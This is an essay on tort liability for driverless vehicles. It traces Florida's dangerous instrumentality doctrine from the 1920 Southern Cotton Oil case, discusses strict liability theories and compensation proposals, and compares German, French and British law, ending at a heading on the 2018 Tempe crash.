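The rule comes from the Supreme Court of Florida's *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920). Barrow, the cashier of the Southern Cotton Oil Company, drove a company car into Pensacola every day to do the firm's banking and shipping. He also often used it to take a young woman to work, and his manager knew. One day, according to Carpenter's *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), she asked him to fetch her raincoat from a nearby house. On that errand he hit Louis Anderson, who was riding a motorcycle.

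The company admitted that Barrow had driven negligently but denied that it was vicariously liable, arguing that fetching a raincoat was not part of a cashier's job. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company. The state supreme court reversed that ruling in 1917, a second jury awarded Anderson $7,500 with interest, and in 1920 the supreme court upheld the award by three votes to two.

The majority held that the purpose of the errand did not matter. A car is "peculiarly dangerous in its operation", so an owner who lets someone else drive it on public roads is liable for that person's negligent driving. If the bakery's driver had borrowed the van for a night out and hit the cyclist, the bakery would be liable in Florida but not in many other states.

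### From fire and loaded guns to cars

The Florida majority presented its rule as an old principle applied to a new machine. English judges had long imposed a very high duty on people who kept fire, floodwater or poisons. In *Dixon v. Bell* (1816), they extended it to loaded guns. A gun's owner had sent a young servant to fetch it, asking that someone make it safe first, and she fired it at a child. Later courts added high explosives, then locomotives, streetcars and the small push cars that ran on railroad tracks. The majority thought the case for cars was at least as strong. It quoted a Kentucky court, which had noted that people can avoid a train by keeping off the tracks, whereas a car can turn as easily as a person.

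Other states' courts had refused to take this step because a car is not dangerous per se. The majority agreed that it is not, but thought this irrelevant. Wild animals and high explosives are dangerous per se because they can injure someone without any human operating them. Cars in a garage are "almost as harmless as canary birds", and so are locomotives in a roundhouse, but both become dangerous once someone drives them. The majority complained that the other courts had judged the car as "a machine at rest".

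This reasoning needs a limit, because an ax is also harmless until someone swings it. The majority quoted a Mississippi court's observation that axes and scythes are just as deadly when misused, yet no employer is liable merely for handing one to a worker. The Mississippi court proposed asking whether a thing is likely to injure others seriously when people use it in the usual way for its intended purpose. A car meets this test because ordinary driving puts strangers at risk. The criminal law's use test for deadly weapons, by contrast, looks at a single occasion.

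The majority also relied on death statistics. Xenophon Huddy, who wrote a leading treatise on automobile law, had called the belief that cars are dangerous "a mistaken view". In his first edition, he supported this with figures from Chicago, where cars had caused only five of the 3,482 deaths reported to the coroner in 1905. By 1919, cars were killing 420 people a year in the surrounding county, more than railroads (208) and streetcars (132) combined. Nationwide, cars killed 7,525 people in 1918 and railroads killed 8,610.

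These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous each car was. A safety organization quoted in the opinion reported that deaths were rising almost exactly in line with the number of cars, which suggests that each car was about as deadly as before. The totals still matter for a rule about compensation, because every additional death or injury leaves someone with losses that a driver may be unable to pay.

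Finally, the majority argued that Florida's legislature would not have regulated cars so heavily unless they were dangerous. The state already required owners to register their cars and fit adequate brakes and lights, set speed limits, and made chauffeurs pass an examination. The majority saw no reason to call a car dangerous when upholding a speed limit but harmless when a victim sued. Premise 2 of the weapons argument runs the other way, from the danger to how governments should regulate. The majority's inference is also shaky, since legislators have other reasons to regulate, such as raising revenue or identifying stolen cars.

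The court's inference gives an odd result for driverless cars. Florida's driver-licensing chapter does not apply to a fully autonomous vehicle running without a human operator, under the Florida Statutes' *Exemption* (2025). By the court's logic, the legislature would seem to consider such a vehicle less dangerous than an ordinary car. A simpler explanation for the exemption is that a driving license makes little sense for software.

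Justice Ellis dissented, joined by Justice West. Anderson's lawyers had based the case on Barrow acting within the scope of his job as an employee, but Ellis thought the evidence plainly showed that he was on a private errand. There might be good reasons to make owners pay anyway, Ellis wrote, but that was for the legislature to decide, and a court "should not outstrip the lawmaking body in its effort to meet public opinion".

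The majority's grouping of cars with loaded guns affected only who pays after a negligent crash. It did not bring cars under the rules on buying or carrying guns, just as the earlier decisions had not brought locomotives under them. The majority therefore accepted premise 1 of the weapons argument in full, and even relied on a case about a gun, without treating the car as a weapon. It also found the car dangerous with Barrow driving, so the decision does not support putting only driverless cars in the same class as guns.

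### Why other states refused

Under Florida's rule, the victim must prove that the driver was negligent but does not have to prove that the owner was. If the driver blacked out without warning, neither is liable. The older rule for explosives and similar things was harsher, because the keeper could be liable even if nobody had been careless. Whether driving itself should carry the same strict liability is a separate question.

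Carpenter reported that courts elsewhere rejected the rule because a car was not the kind of thing to which the old doctrine had applied. By then, most states had stopped using the doctrine even for employers whose workers misused dangerous things. The Florida majority quoted another treatise, which had suggested that the growing popularity of cars was influencing judges. That seems plausible, since it is awkward to call something extraordinarily dangerous when many people own one.

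Many of these states still wanted a solvent owner to pay when a careless driver could not. Some courts adopted the family purpose doctrine, which makes a parent who provides a car for the household liable for a relative's negligent driving. Carpenter also listed statutes in New York, California, Michigan, Iowa, Idaho and the District of Columbia that made owners liable for anyone who drove with their permission. These statutes produced nearly the same result as Florida's doctrine, but through the legislature, as Ellis preferred.

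Florida's judges also had doubts about the rule. Carpenter described decisions in 1925 and 1926 that limited it to employers, and the court's claim that it had never meant to go further. But in 1931 the court held a father liable for a crash caused by his adult son, who had borrowed the car. In 1947 it extended the rule to car rental companies and overruled the narrower decisions. Couriel (2023) noted in *Emerson v. Lambert* that Florida still "stands alone" in using the dangerous instrumentality doctrine this way.

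The doctrine differs from negligent entrustment, which nearly every state recognizes and which makes a person liable for carelessly handing a dangerous object to someone plainly unfit to use it. The Florida House of Representatives' *Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (2019), a staff analysis of a bill, gives the example of *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), in which a store sold a rifle to a drunk man who shot his girlfriend and left her quadriplegic. The state supreme court held that she could sue the store but had to show that the store itself had been negligent. The owner of a borrowed car in Florida can be liable without proof of the owner's own negligence, so in this respect the state's tort law is stricter about lending a car than about selling a gun.

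| Rule | Who pays, besides the driver | Must that person have been careless? | Would it cover Barrow's errand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability of employers | The driver's employer | No | Probably not, since the errand was private |
| Negligent entrustment | Whoever handed over the car | Yes | Only if the company knew Barrow was unfit to drive |
| Family purpose doctrine | The parent who provides the family car | No | No, since the car belonged to a company |
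| Owner-liability statute | The owner, if the driver had permission | No | Probably |
| Dangerous instrumentality | The owner, if the driver had permission | No | Yes |

### Golf carts, a tractor and a loader

Florida's courts later applied the doctrine to trucks, buses, airplanes and forklifts. In *Meister v. Fisher* (1984), the state supreme court added golf carts, even those driven on a golf course. In *Rippy v. Shepard* (Labarga, 2012), it added farm tractors because they are heavy, powerful and often seen on public roads.

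The widest extension came by four votes to three in 2018. Anthony Newton was standing in a trailer, packing down debris, when the operator of a leased loader dropped a tree stump into it. The stump rolled over Newton's hand and cut off a finger. He sued the company that had leased out the loader, and Justice Quince (2018), in *Newton v. Caterpillar Financial Services Corp*, held that a loader is a dangerous instrumentality. Her opinion considers four main factors, none of which is decisive alone:

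- whether the machine is a motor vehicle
- whether people often operate it near the public
- how dangerous it is compared with things already on the list
- how heavily the legislature regulates it

The loader weighed 8,000 pounds and could lift 2,300 pounds to about 9.5 feet. Newton's expert said that its potential momentum was in the range of other dangerous instrumentalities. That is believable, because even at 8 mph a machine of that weight has about half the momentum of an ordinary car at 30 mph. But the loader's momentum had nothing to do with Newton's injury, which came from a falling stump. The three dissenters argued only that the court had no jurisdiction, because the ruling under review did not conflict with any earlier decision. They did not discuss whether a loader is dangerous.

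In the tractor case, Justice Polston had made a broader objection in dissent, that "the doctrine has become arbitrary". It covered forklifts, which were not motor vehicles under the statutes, but not trailers, which were. Some judges counted accidents, while others looked at size and lifting power. Some considered where people usually operate a machine, and others where it was when it hurt someone. He feared that including golf carts had set the standard so low that almost anything would meet it, asking, "What instrumentality would not seem more dangerous than a golf cart?"

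Labarga answered that no single test decides these cases and that the golf cart is not the standard. This does not really answer the complaint, since a judge given a list of factors with no weights can still go either way. The uncertainty matters a good deal to a company that leases out cranes, but little for driverless cars and trucks, which are motor vehicles, use public roads, and weigh as much and travel as fast as the vehicles already covered.

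### What legislators took back

Since 1986 Florida's legislature has mostly narrowed the doctrine. It first protected companies that lease cars for a year or more, if the customer carries enough insurance. In 1999 it limited what rental companies and private owners must pay. Under the Florida Statutes' *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024), a private person who lends a car can owe up to $100,000 for one person's injuries, or $300,000 for everyone hurt in the crash, plus up to $50,000 for property damage. If the driver has too little insurance, the owner can owe up to another $500,000 for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages.

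*Emerson v. Lambert* shows how low these limits are for a serious injury. In 2015 Kyle Lambert, aged 21, was driving his father's car when he hit Bruce Emerson, a motorcyclist, and left him quadriplegic. The final judgment was about $18.9 million. The father, as owner, owed $600,000, about 3% of the total. The trial court held Kyle's mother liable for the full sum because she was the car's main driver and had let Kyle take it that evening. The state supreme court ruled in her favor, five to one, partly because holding her liable would have let victims get around the limit whenever a family shared a car. Justice Labarga dissented, arguing that whoever decides to hand over the car should be liable and that the ruling would leave badly injured people with too little compensation.

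Congress went further in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, now in the U.S. Code as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. A company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is not liable for a customer's crash merely because it owns the vehicle. It can still be liable for its own negligence, such as renting out a car with bad brakes, and states can still require it to carry insurance. The Florida Supreme Court accepted in 2011 that this federal law overrides the state's doctrine.

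The Graves Amendment covers motor vehicles, and firms that lease out construction equipment wanted similar protection after the loader decision. The legislature granted it in 2019, according to the Florida Senate's *Lessor Liability Under Special Mobile Equipment Leases*. A lessor of cranes, loaders and similar machines is no longer liable for the customer's negligence if the lease requires proof of insurance, such as $750,000 in combined coverage. This protection remains even if the customer lets the insurance lapse, so an injured worker could be unable to collect from either the lessor or the customer.

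### Applying the doctrine to a driverless car

Waymo moved to driverless testing in Tampa, Florida, in July 2026, as DeVine (2026) reported in *Waymo expansion*, and opened to the public there in October. Suppose one of these cars runs a red light and injures a cyclist. To use the dangerous instrumentality doctrine, the cyclist must show that someone owned the car and entrusted it to another person, who used it negligently.

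Ownership is the easiest part of the doctrine to apply. Most robotaxis belong to the company that operates them or to a firm that leases them to that company, and a Cybercab may now belong to a private buyer.

Entrustment is harder to establish when software does the driving. Southern Cotton Oil gave its car to Barrow, who could choose where to go and how to drive. Software is part of the car, and it sounds strange to say that an owner entrusts a car to part of itself. But the court has explained that an owner who hands over a car accepts the driver's judgment and the liability that comes with it, and someone who sends out an empty Cybercab accepts the software's decisions in much the same way. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, argues that deploying a driving system while keeping ownership and control of the car may be entrustment enough.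 Smatko works for a firm that represents injured people, so this is an advocate's argument.

A private owner could respond by citing the exception for repair shops. An owner is not liable when a mechanic crashes the car, because the owner rarely has any control over it once a repair shop has it. A Cybercab has no steering wheel and its buyer cannot change how the software drives, so the buyer arguably has no more control than someone who has left a car at a garage. But a garage keeps a car briefly and for a limited purpose, whereas the buyer of a Cybercab decides every day whether to send it out.

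The last requirement, a negligent user, is the hardest to meet. There are several candidates:

- **The passenger.** In a robotaxi, the passenger only chooses a destination, which is not negligent driving.
- **A remote driver.** Florida allows a person to drive some vehicles from a distance, and a Florida Senate summary of the 2019 law explains that this person must be in the United States and hold a license. If a remote driver ran the light, the doctrine would apply much as it did to Barrow.
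- **The company behind the software.** A company can be negligent, but the cyclist would have to prove that it designed, tested or ran the system carelessly. That is much harder than proving that a car ran a red light.
- **The software.** A court could judge the driving as if a person had done it, and going through a red light would normally count as negligent. But software is not a legal person, and courts do not ordinarily find that an object was negligent.

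Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the automated driving system, when engaged, "shall be deemed to be the operator" of the vehicle. An earlier version, in the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), gave that role to the person who switched the system on, who could at least have been a defendant.

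But the current rule applies only "for purposes of this chapter", meaning the state's traffic code, and only unless the context requires otherwise. It does not make the software negligent or make the owner pay for what the software does. The limits on owner liability are in a different chapter, which defines an operator as a "person who is in actual physical control" of a vehicle. In that chapter, a person can be a company but not a computer program.

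No court appears to have decided the point. In June 2026, Smatko knew of no reported Florida trial or appellate decision on injuries caused by a fully autonomous vehicle. *Benavides v. Tesla*, the best-known Florida case about driving software, involved driver assistance with a human at the wheel.

There are good arguments for and against applying the doctrine to driverless cars. The concurring opinion that the 1920 majority adopted applied its principles to any machine that "materially increases the hazards of travel upon the public highways". A driverless car is dangerous because of its "weight, speed and mechanism", as Barrow's car was. Later courts have described the doctrine as a way to pay for the "carnage on our roads", and an injured cyclist's bills are the same whether a person or software was driving. Against this, Waymo's record suggests that replacing human drivers with its software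 reduces the hazards of city travel, although the 1920 court did not ask whether Barrow's car was safer than a horse. More importantly, the *Emerson* majority declined to expand liability in a field that the legislature had chosen to restrict. The present court would probably leave driverless cars to the legislature, much as Ellis wanted in 1920.

If a court did extend the doctrine, private owners and robotaxi companies would owe very different amounts. The limits on private owners' liability apply to someone who "loans a motor vehicle to any permissive user". A victim's lawyer might argue that software is not such a user, so the limits do not apply. But that argument would also undermine the claim that the owner had entrusted the car to anyone, so the lawyer probably could not make both. If the limits applied, a private owner would owe at most $600,000 for one person's injuries.

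A robotaxi company could not use those limits, because they do not cover vehicles that an owner other than a rental company uses commercially in its ordinary business. The Graves Amendment probably would not protect the company either, since a passenger who buys a ride does not rent the car. The amendment might protect a separate leasing firm that owned the fleet. Robotaxis on a ride-hailing network must carry at least $1 million in liability insurance, while Florida's general standard of financial responsibility is only $10,000 for injury to one person.

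The cyclist could already sue a company like Waymo, which develops the software and runs the service, so the doctrine would mainly change what the cyclist has to prove. The cyclist could rely on the fact that the car ran the red light, without having to find the flaw in the code or the careless decision that caused it.

The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) aimed to provide "reasonable certainty in the allocation of liability" for makers and developers of driving systems. It would have limited their liability for certain injuries and allowed punitive damages only in some circumstances, according to LobbyTools (2026). It died in committee in March. If the bill had passed and the courts had then refused to extend the owner's liability, some people hit by a privately owned driverless car might have had nobody to sue except an owner who had done nothing wrong.

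## Abnormally dangerous activity: strict liability for driving

Florida's owner rule applies only if someone drove carelessly. For a few activities, American courts drop that requirement and make whoever carries on the activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Blasting is the standard example. If driverless vehicles belonged in this group, supporters of the weak reading of the weapons argument would get much of what they want without a weapons statute.

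### From a burst reservoir to the Restatement

The doctrine comes from an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. The water burst through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine that Thomas Fletcher operated. Rylands had to pay for the damage, even though he had not been careless himself and the law did not hold him responsible for the carelessness of independent contractors.

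Justice Blackburn, in the court below, reasoned that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it at their peril. Lord Cairns, in the House of Lords, relied on the reservoir being a "non-natural" use of the land. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* explains that this phrase could mean a use that departs from a state of nature, an uncommon use, or one that does not suit the place. Blackburn left road traffic out of the rule because he thought that it could not move without some risk to people near it, and that those people accept the risk and so must prove negligence.

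The American Law Institute put its own version into the first Restatement of Torts in 1938, for "ultrahazardous" activities that were not in common usage. The second Restatement, in 1977, changed the label to "abnormally dangerous" and told judges to weigh six factors in its section 520, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, quotes:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how likely the harm is to be great
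- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- whether it suits the place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the third Restatement (2010) has only two requirements. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a factor. Simons (2009) notes in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* that the Restatement describes "a range of specific strict-liability doctrines", including rules for wild animals and straying livestock. The American Law Institute does not claim that one principle explains all of strict liability.

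### Why driving does not qualify

Road crashes kill nearly 40,000 Americans a year, far more than blasting does, yet a pedestrian hit by a driver has to prove negligence. The main reason is that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities excludes those in common usage. The Institute treats an activity as common if a large fraction of the community engages in it, and gives driving as an example. A single company's activity can also be common if it is "pervasive within the community", as when a gas utility has pipes under every street. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) writes that courts have also treated dams, petroleum storage and firework displays as common.

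Driving may also fail the risk requirement, which assumes that everyone takes reasonable care. Total deaths are high because Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, but a ten-mile trip has only about a 1 in 8 million chance of involving a death. NHTSA has linked 94% of crashes to human choice or error, so reasonable care might remove much of the danger.

In an earlier draft, *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018), Shavell instead measures the danger by the risk that remains when people behave in ways that courts would in practice accept as careful. Courts seldom learn that a driver glanced at a phone or failed to check a mirror, so that risk would include many of the 5,376 pedestrian deaths caused by vehicles in 2015.

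Shavell would abolish the common-usage requirement. Suppose strict liability is worth imposing on the only person in a town who does something dangerous. If a thousand neighbors take up the same activity, each creates the same danger, but the requirement now exempts them all from strict liability. Judge Richard Posner has defended the requirement by arguing that common activities are presumably valuable, so liability would not reduce them much. Shavell replies that the owner of a poisonous snake may value it as much as other people value a poodle. He adds that people decide how much to drive as well as whether to, so liability could still reduce their mileage.

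Strict liability for driving seems right for harm that runs mostly one way, such as cars hitting pedestrians. Shavell does not propose it between two drivers, since both cars usually take damage. His claim that only the United States limits strict liability to uncommon activities is a little too strong. In 2003 the House of Lords confined *Rylands* to "extraordinary and unusual" uses of land, which is close to the American rule.

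### Driverless cars and trucks under the test

Steven Wittenberg suggests treating automated driving as an abnormally dangerous activity, as an alternative to product-defect claims. The outcome depends largely on how a judge describes the activity. If it is "driving", it has been common for a century, which weighs against strict liability. But courts sometimes treat one kind of driving separately because of an added danger. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from its truck in Washington state, and a 17-year-old girl died when the spilled fuel caught fire around her car. The state's supreme court imposed strict liability for hauling gasoline in bulk, even though hauling freight is common.

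A judge could similarly treat driverless vehicles as a separate category. They were plainly uncommon a decade ago, when a few companies were running small test fleets. They are now hard to call uncommon in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars may be as much a part of daily life as a utility's pipes, but they might still be uncommon in a city where Waymo has just arrived. Two cyclists hit by the same model of car in different cities could then face different rules, and strict liability would stop applying in each city as the service grew there.

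Even an early test fleet might not have met the risk requirement. Reasonable care, such as leaving the car's emergency braking on, would probably have prevented Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. So although her death looks like the best evidence of extreme danger, it is evidence of negligence more than of a danger that care cannot remove. Waymo's later record of 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers makes the requirement even harder to meet. A judge who accepts the negligence rule for human drivers could hardly call the risk from Waymo's cars "highly significant."

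Driverless heavy trucks are a better candidate for strict liability. Few companies run them, and their record is too short to show that they are safe. But a short record does not prove high risk, and the truck's mass and speed add little to the victim's argument, because courts apply negligence to ordinary trucks.

Posner's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) supports the same conclusion. A railroad tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago, and the railroad sought to hold the shipper strictly liable. Posner refused because careful maintenance and inspection would have prevented the leak, so liability for negligence was enough. The maker of a driverless truck could make the same argument about software testing. A driverless gasoline tanker might well carry strict liability in Washington, but the reason would be the gasoline, not the lack of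 a driver.

### George Fletcher's argument from unequal risk

The legal scholar George Fletcher offers a different explanation of strict liability in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), arguing that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from harm. People must put up with risks that they impose on one another in about equal measure. But someone who imposes a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than the risk they face in return owes compensation for the harm it causes, however useful the activity is, unless they have an excuse such as unavoidable ignorance.

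Fletcher uses flying as an example. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who hits another plane should pay only if negligent. A homeowner below doesn't endanger the planes, so a pilot should pay for damage on the ground even if not negligent. Drivers also endanger each other about equally, but Fletcher thinks driving imposes an unequal risk on pedestrians. The difference in kinetic energy supports this view, since a 75 kg person walking at 1.4 meters per second has about 74 joules and a car at 30 mph has about 2,400 times as much.

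Most pedestrians also drive, however, and Fletcher asks in a footnote how to treat a motorist who is hit while walking to a parked car. If risks at different times can cancel out, that motorist has no complaint. This reasoning does not apply to children or blind people, who never drive. It applies even less to a robotaxi company, which is never a pedestrian and may not even share the physical danger of a collision with another car, because its own car is often empty. The danger is already very unequal when a human-driven truck hits a car, because the car's occupants undergo nearly all of the change in speed.

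Fletcher's principle therefore supports strict liability for driverless vehicles, but it supports strict liability for human drivers toward pedestrians at least as strongly. Waymo's cars injure pedestrians far less often than human drivers do, so they impose a much smaller unequal risk. Anyone who relied on Fletcher to support the weapons argument would have to apply strict liability to ordinary cars first.

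The principle is also hard to apply. Fletcher admits that it does not settle whether a driver and a cyclist impose the same kind of risk on each other. Shavell objects that it could forbid strict liability even where everyone would gain from it. For example, farmers' brush fires sometimes spread to one another's fields, and if each farmer had to pay for the damage, they might all burn less and take more care.

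### Vladeck's proposal and Abraham and Rabin's fund

Some proposals would hold the makers of driverless vehicles strictly liable because it is hard to prove what went wrong in the software, not because the vehicles are unusually dangerous. In 2014 the law professor David Vladeck proposed "common enterprise liability", under which the manufacturer and the makers of the car's components would all be strictly liable. A victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

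Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, think that Vladeck worries too much about which company caused a crash, since a carmaker can settle that by contract with its suppliers. They propose a national fund modeled on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without asking whether the employer was careless. They call it manufacturer enterprise responsibility. It would work like this:

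- **Who pays.** Makers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles would finance the fund through assessments.
- **Who is covered.** Occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders could claim for any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle.
- **What they receive.** The fund would pay medical bills, lost wages and a fixed scale of amounts for serious pain and suffering. It would not cover damage to property.
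- **What they give up.** With a few exceptions, they could not sue the manufacturer over a defect.
- **What is left out.** The fund would not cover injuries caused by an owner's own negligence, such as failing to install a software update.

The fund would begin only when about 25% of registered vehicles were highly automated. That is more than 70 million of the nearly 300 million vehicles registered in the United States, and reaching it will probably take decades. Abraham and Rabin expect the existing rules to be adequate until then, because most crashes will still involve human drivers. But a software defect is just as hard to prove when few other cars use software, so the cyclist in the red-light example already has that problem.

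Their scheme does not entirely avoid arguments about fault either. It would exclude a pedestrian who "stepped directly in front" of a car, on the ground that such an injury does not arise from the car's operation. Many pedestrian cases depend on whether the car should have detected the person in time, so lawyers could end up arguing over the same evidence to decide whether the exclusion applies.

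In the Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents*, the law professor Kyle Logue would go further and make manufacturers liable for crashes involving all cars, including those that people drive. The American Association for Justice represents trial lawyers, who earn their living from injury suits. In *Driven to Safety* (2017), it saw no need for reform in the short term but thought strict liability might one day prove the most efficient system.

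### Cost, incentives and innovation

Shavell's main argument for strict liability is that it encourages precautions that courts cannot judge. If a blasting firm can spend $1,000 on a barrier that prevents $5,000 of expected harm, strict liability gives it a reason to buy the barrier even if no court would ever know about it. Under negligence, the firm may decide not to buy it. Software companies make many such decisions, such as how many dusk crossings to simulate before an update, and outsiders can seldom judge them.

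Negligence also doesn't cover some choices about which vehicles to put on the road. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* uses the example of an SUV, which puts other people at more risk even when its owner drives carefully. A robotaxi company faces a similar choice between a small two-seater and a large van, and strict liability would make it pay for the extra harm the van causes.

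The most serious objection is that strict liability could keep safer vehicles off the road. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi expect manufacturers to face more liability even as crashes become rarer, because a victim can nearly always argue that the software should have avoided the collision. In 2017 a motorcyclist in San Francisco ran into a General Motors test car, and General Motors settled even though the police blamed the motorcyclist. Marchant and Bazzi also think juries will be harsh on unfamiliar technology.

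Strict liability can cost a driverless-car company more or less than negligence costs human drivers, depending on how much safer its vehicles are. Suppose human drivers and their insurers pay for a share *f* of the injuries in their crashes, since some victims cannot prove negligence. Suppose also that driverless cars cause *r* times as many injuries per mile as human drivers do, and the companies pay for all of them. If the average payment per compensated injury is the same, the companies pay less per mile than human drivers and their insurers whenever *r* < *f*.

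If *f* is one half and *r* is 0.18, as Waymo's injury-crash rate suggests, the company would pay about 36% of what human drivers pay. Juries would have to award nearly three times as much per injury against the company to cancel this advantage. But a vehicle only 20% safer than a human driver (*r* = 0.8) would cost its company 60% more than human drivers pay, although it would save lives. The objection is therefore serious for new entrants and perhaps for trucks. One solution is to hold human drivers strictly liable too, which would raise *f* to 1 and give the safer vehicle the lower liability cost.

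Small aircraft are the usual example in warnings that liability can discourage innovation. American production fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1993, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits. Congress responded in 1994 by barring most suits over planes more than 18 years old. Recessions and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered. Robotaxi companies can withdraw or update old vehicles, which plane makers could not do with aircraft they had sold decades earlier.

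Strict liability might also bring more claims, though each would be cheaper to resolve because the parties would not dispute fault. Shavell notes that strict liability is the main form of tort liability in France, and he knows of no special concern about litigation costs there.

### Germany, France and Britain

Germany has made a vehicle's keeper, meaning whoever runs it on their own account, strictly liable since 1909. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must pay if the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The basis is *Betriebsgefahr*, the hazard that comes with operating any motor vehicle, so the keeper can be liable even if the vehicle is ordinary and driven well. A pedestrian's claim fails if the cause was force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice applied the law even to a parked car, which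 had caught fire in an underground garage because of an electrical fault.

This rule needed little change for automation because it never depended on a driver's mistake. The legislature doubled the limit on what a keeper owes for deaths and injuries in one crash, from €5 million to €10 million, when automated driving causes the harm. In 2021 it also removed an exemption for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, but only while they are driving themselves without a driver. The keeper of a slow driverless shuttle can therefore be strictly liable when the keeper of a slow tractor is not, although the tractor's driver can still be liable for negligence.

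In *Jand'heur* (1930), France's highest civil court held a department store liable after its delivery truck hit a young girl. Nobody could show that the driver was negligent, but the store had control of the truck. Traffic accidents are now covered by a 1985 statute, known as the Badinter law after the justice minister who introduced it. The driver or keeper of any motor vehicle "involved" in the accident must pay and cannot plead force majeure. An injured pedestrian loses compensation only for an inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16 and people over 70 lose it only if they deliberately sought the injury.

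Britain still requires someone hit by a human driver to prove negligence. Under the 2018 Act, the insurer pays first if a car causes an accident while driving itself, but the Act applies only to vehicles the government has recognized as able to drive themselves. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault. It can also refuse to pay a policyholder who was hurt because they tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update.

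### One collision in three countries

Suppose a robotaxi doing 30 mph hits a woman crossing the street at dusk, away from a crosswalk. She needs surgery, misses months of work and has losses of $200,000. The car's records show the software recognized her a second late, but investigators cannot find out why. A court would put 25% of the blame on her for not looking.

| | United States | Germany | Britain |
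|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays her | The manufacturer or operator, if she wins or settles | The keeper's insurer | The car's insurer |
| What she must prove | A defect, or carelessness by a company, that caused the crash | That the car's operation injured her | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |
| Does she need to explain the software's delay? | Probably | No | No |
| Effect of her share of the blame | She gets $150,000 in most states, nothing in a few | She gets about $150,000 | She gets about $150,000 |
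| If no software could have avoided her | Probably nothing | Reduced compensation | Unclear |
| If a person had been driving | She must prove negligence | The keeper is still strictly liable | She must prove negligence |

If no software could have avoided the woman, the British answer is unclear, because the Act does not define "caused". An insurer could argue that a car that did everything possible did not cause the accident. A German keeper cannot escape liability so easily, though German courts can reduce the compensation to nothing if the pedestrian was grossly careless. In France the woman would probably receive the full $200,000, because failing to look is rarely an inexcusable fault.

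In the United States, medical insurance or a state no-fault scheme might pay some of the bills of a woman hit by a self-driving car, but to recover the rest she would need experts to examine software that belongs to the company she is suing. A lawyer might not take a smaller case. German law gives her the same claim against the car's keeper whether a person or software was driving. In Britain she is better off if software was driving, although the injury is the same and the car may well be safer than one with a human driver. The best justification for that difference is that a human driver can testify about what happened.

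## Dangerous equipment and dangerous systems

A cracked brake hose and software that recognizes a pedestrian a second late can cause the same injury, but engineers prevent the two failures in different ways. Strict liability allows a court to compensate the victim without finding out which failure occurred, but anyone trying to prevent the next crash needs to know.

Dangerous equipment, as used here, is a machine, such as a table saw or the bakery's van, whose danger comes from its physical properties and whose operator manages that danger. A dangerous system is a combination of machine, software, people and procedures whose danger comes from how the parts decide and interact. One example is a robotaxi service, which includes the cars, the driving software, the maps, the remote staff and the company's rules for taking cars off the road.

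The distinction between dangerous equipment and dangerous systems is analytical, not settled law. A judge might ask whether a thing is dangerous per se, or whether a product is defective, but not which of these two categories it fits. Many crashes fit both. If the van's hose cracks, the equipment has failed. If the bakery sets delivery times that drivers can meet only by answering the phone on the road, the crash comes partly from a system.

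| | Dangerous equipment | Dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger lies | Mass, speed, blades, heat | How software, people and procedures respond to events and to each other |
| Who controls it | The operator | Developers, the operating company and remote staff, each in part |
| Which precautions work | Guards, maintenance, trained operators | Testing the whole, independent backups, monitoring, power to stop the fleet |
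| What evidence shows fault | A broken part or an operator's mistake | Software logs, design decisions, test results, staffing records |
| How failures spread | Usually one machine at a time | To every vehicle with the same software |

The difference in the last row is one of degree, since one factory can also put the same bad part in millions of cars. But Takata's airbag inflators failed one by one as the propellant aged, while within days a bad software release can change how a whole fleet drives.

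### Three engineering standards

Vehicle engineers already divide the work in a similar way. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts, such as a radar unit that fails. ISO 21448 covers harm that happens when nothing is broken but the design cannot cope with the situation, such as when a camera works as specified but cannot pick out a dark coat at night. UL 4600, from the American product-safety organization UL, calls for a safety case covering the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and operation, but does not prescribe a fixed set of tests.

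Premise 3 of the weapons argument, that no licensed human restrains the vehicle, corresponds to a factor in ISO 26262's risk grading. Engineers grade each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver or someone else could keep control. With nobody at the wheel, the grade for control will usually be the worst one, so the parts involved must meet stricter requirements.

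### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

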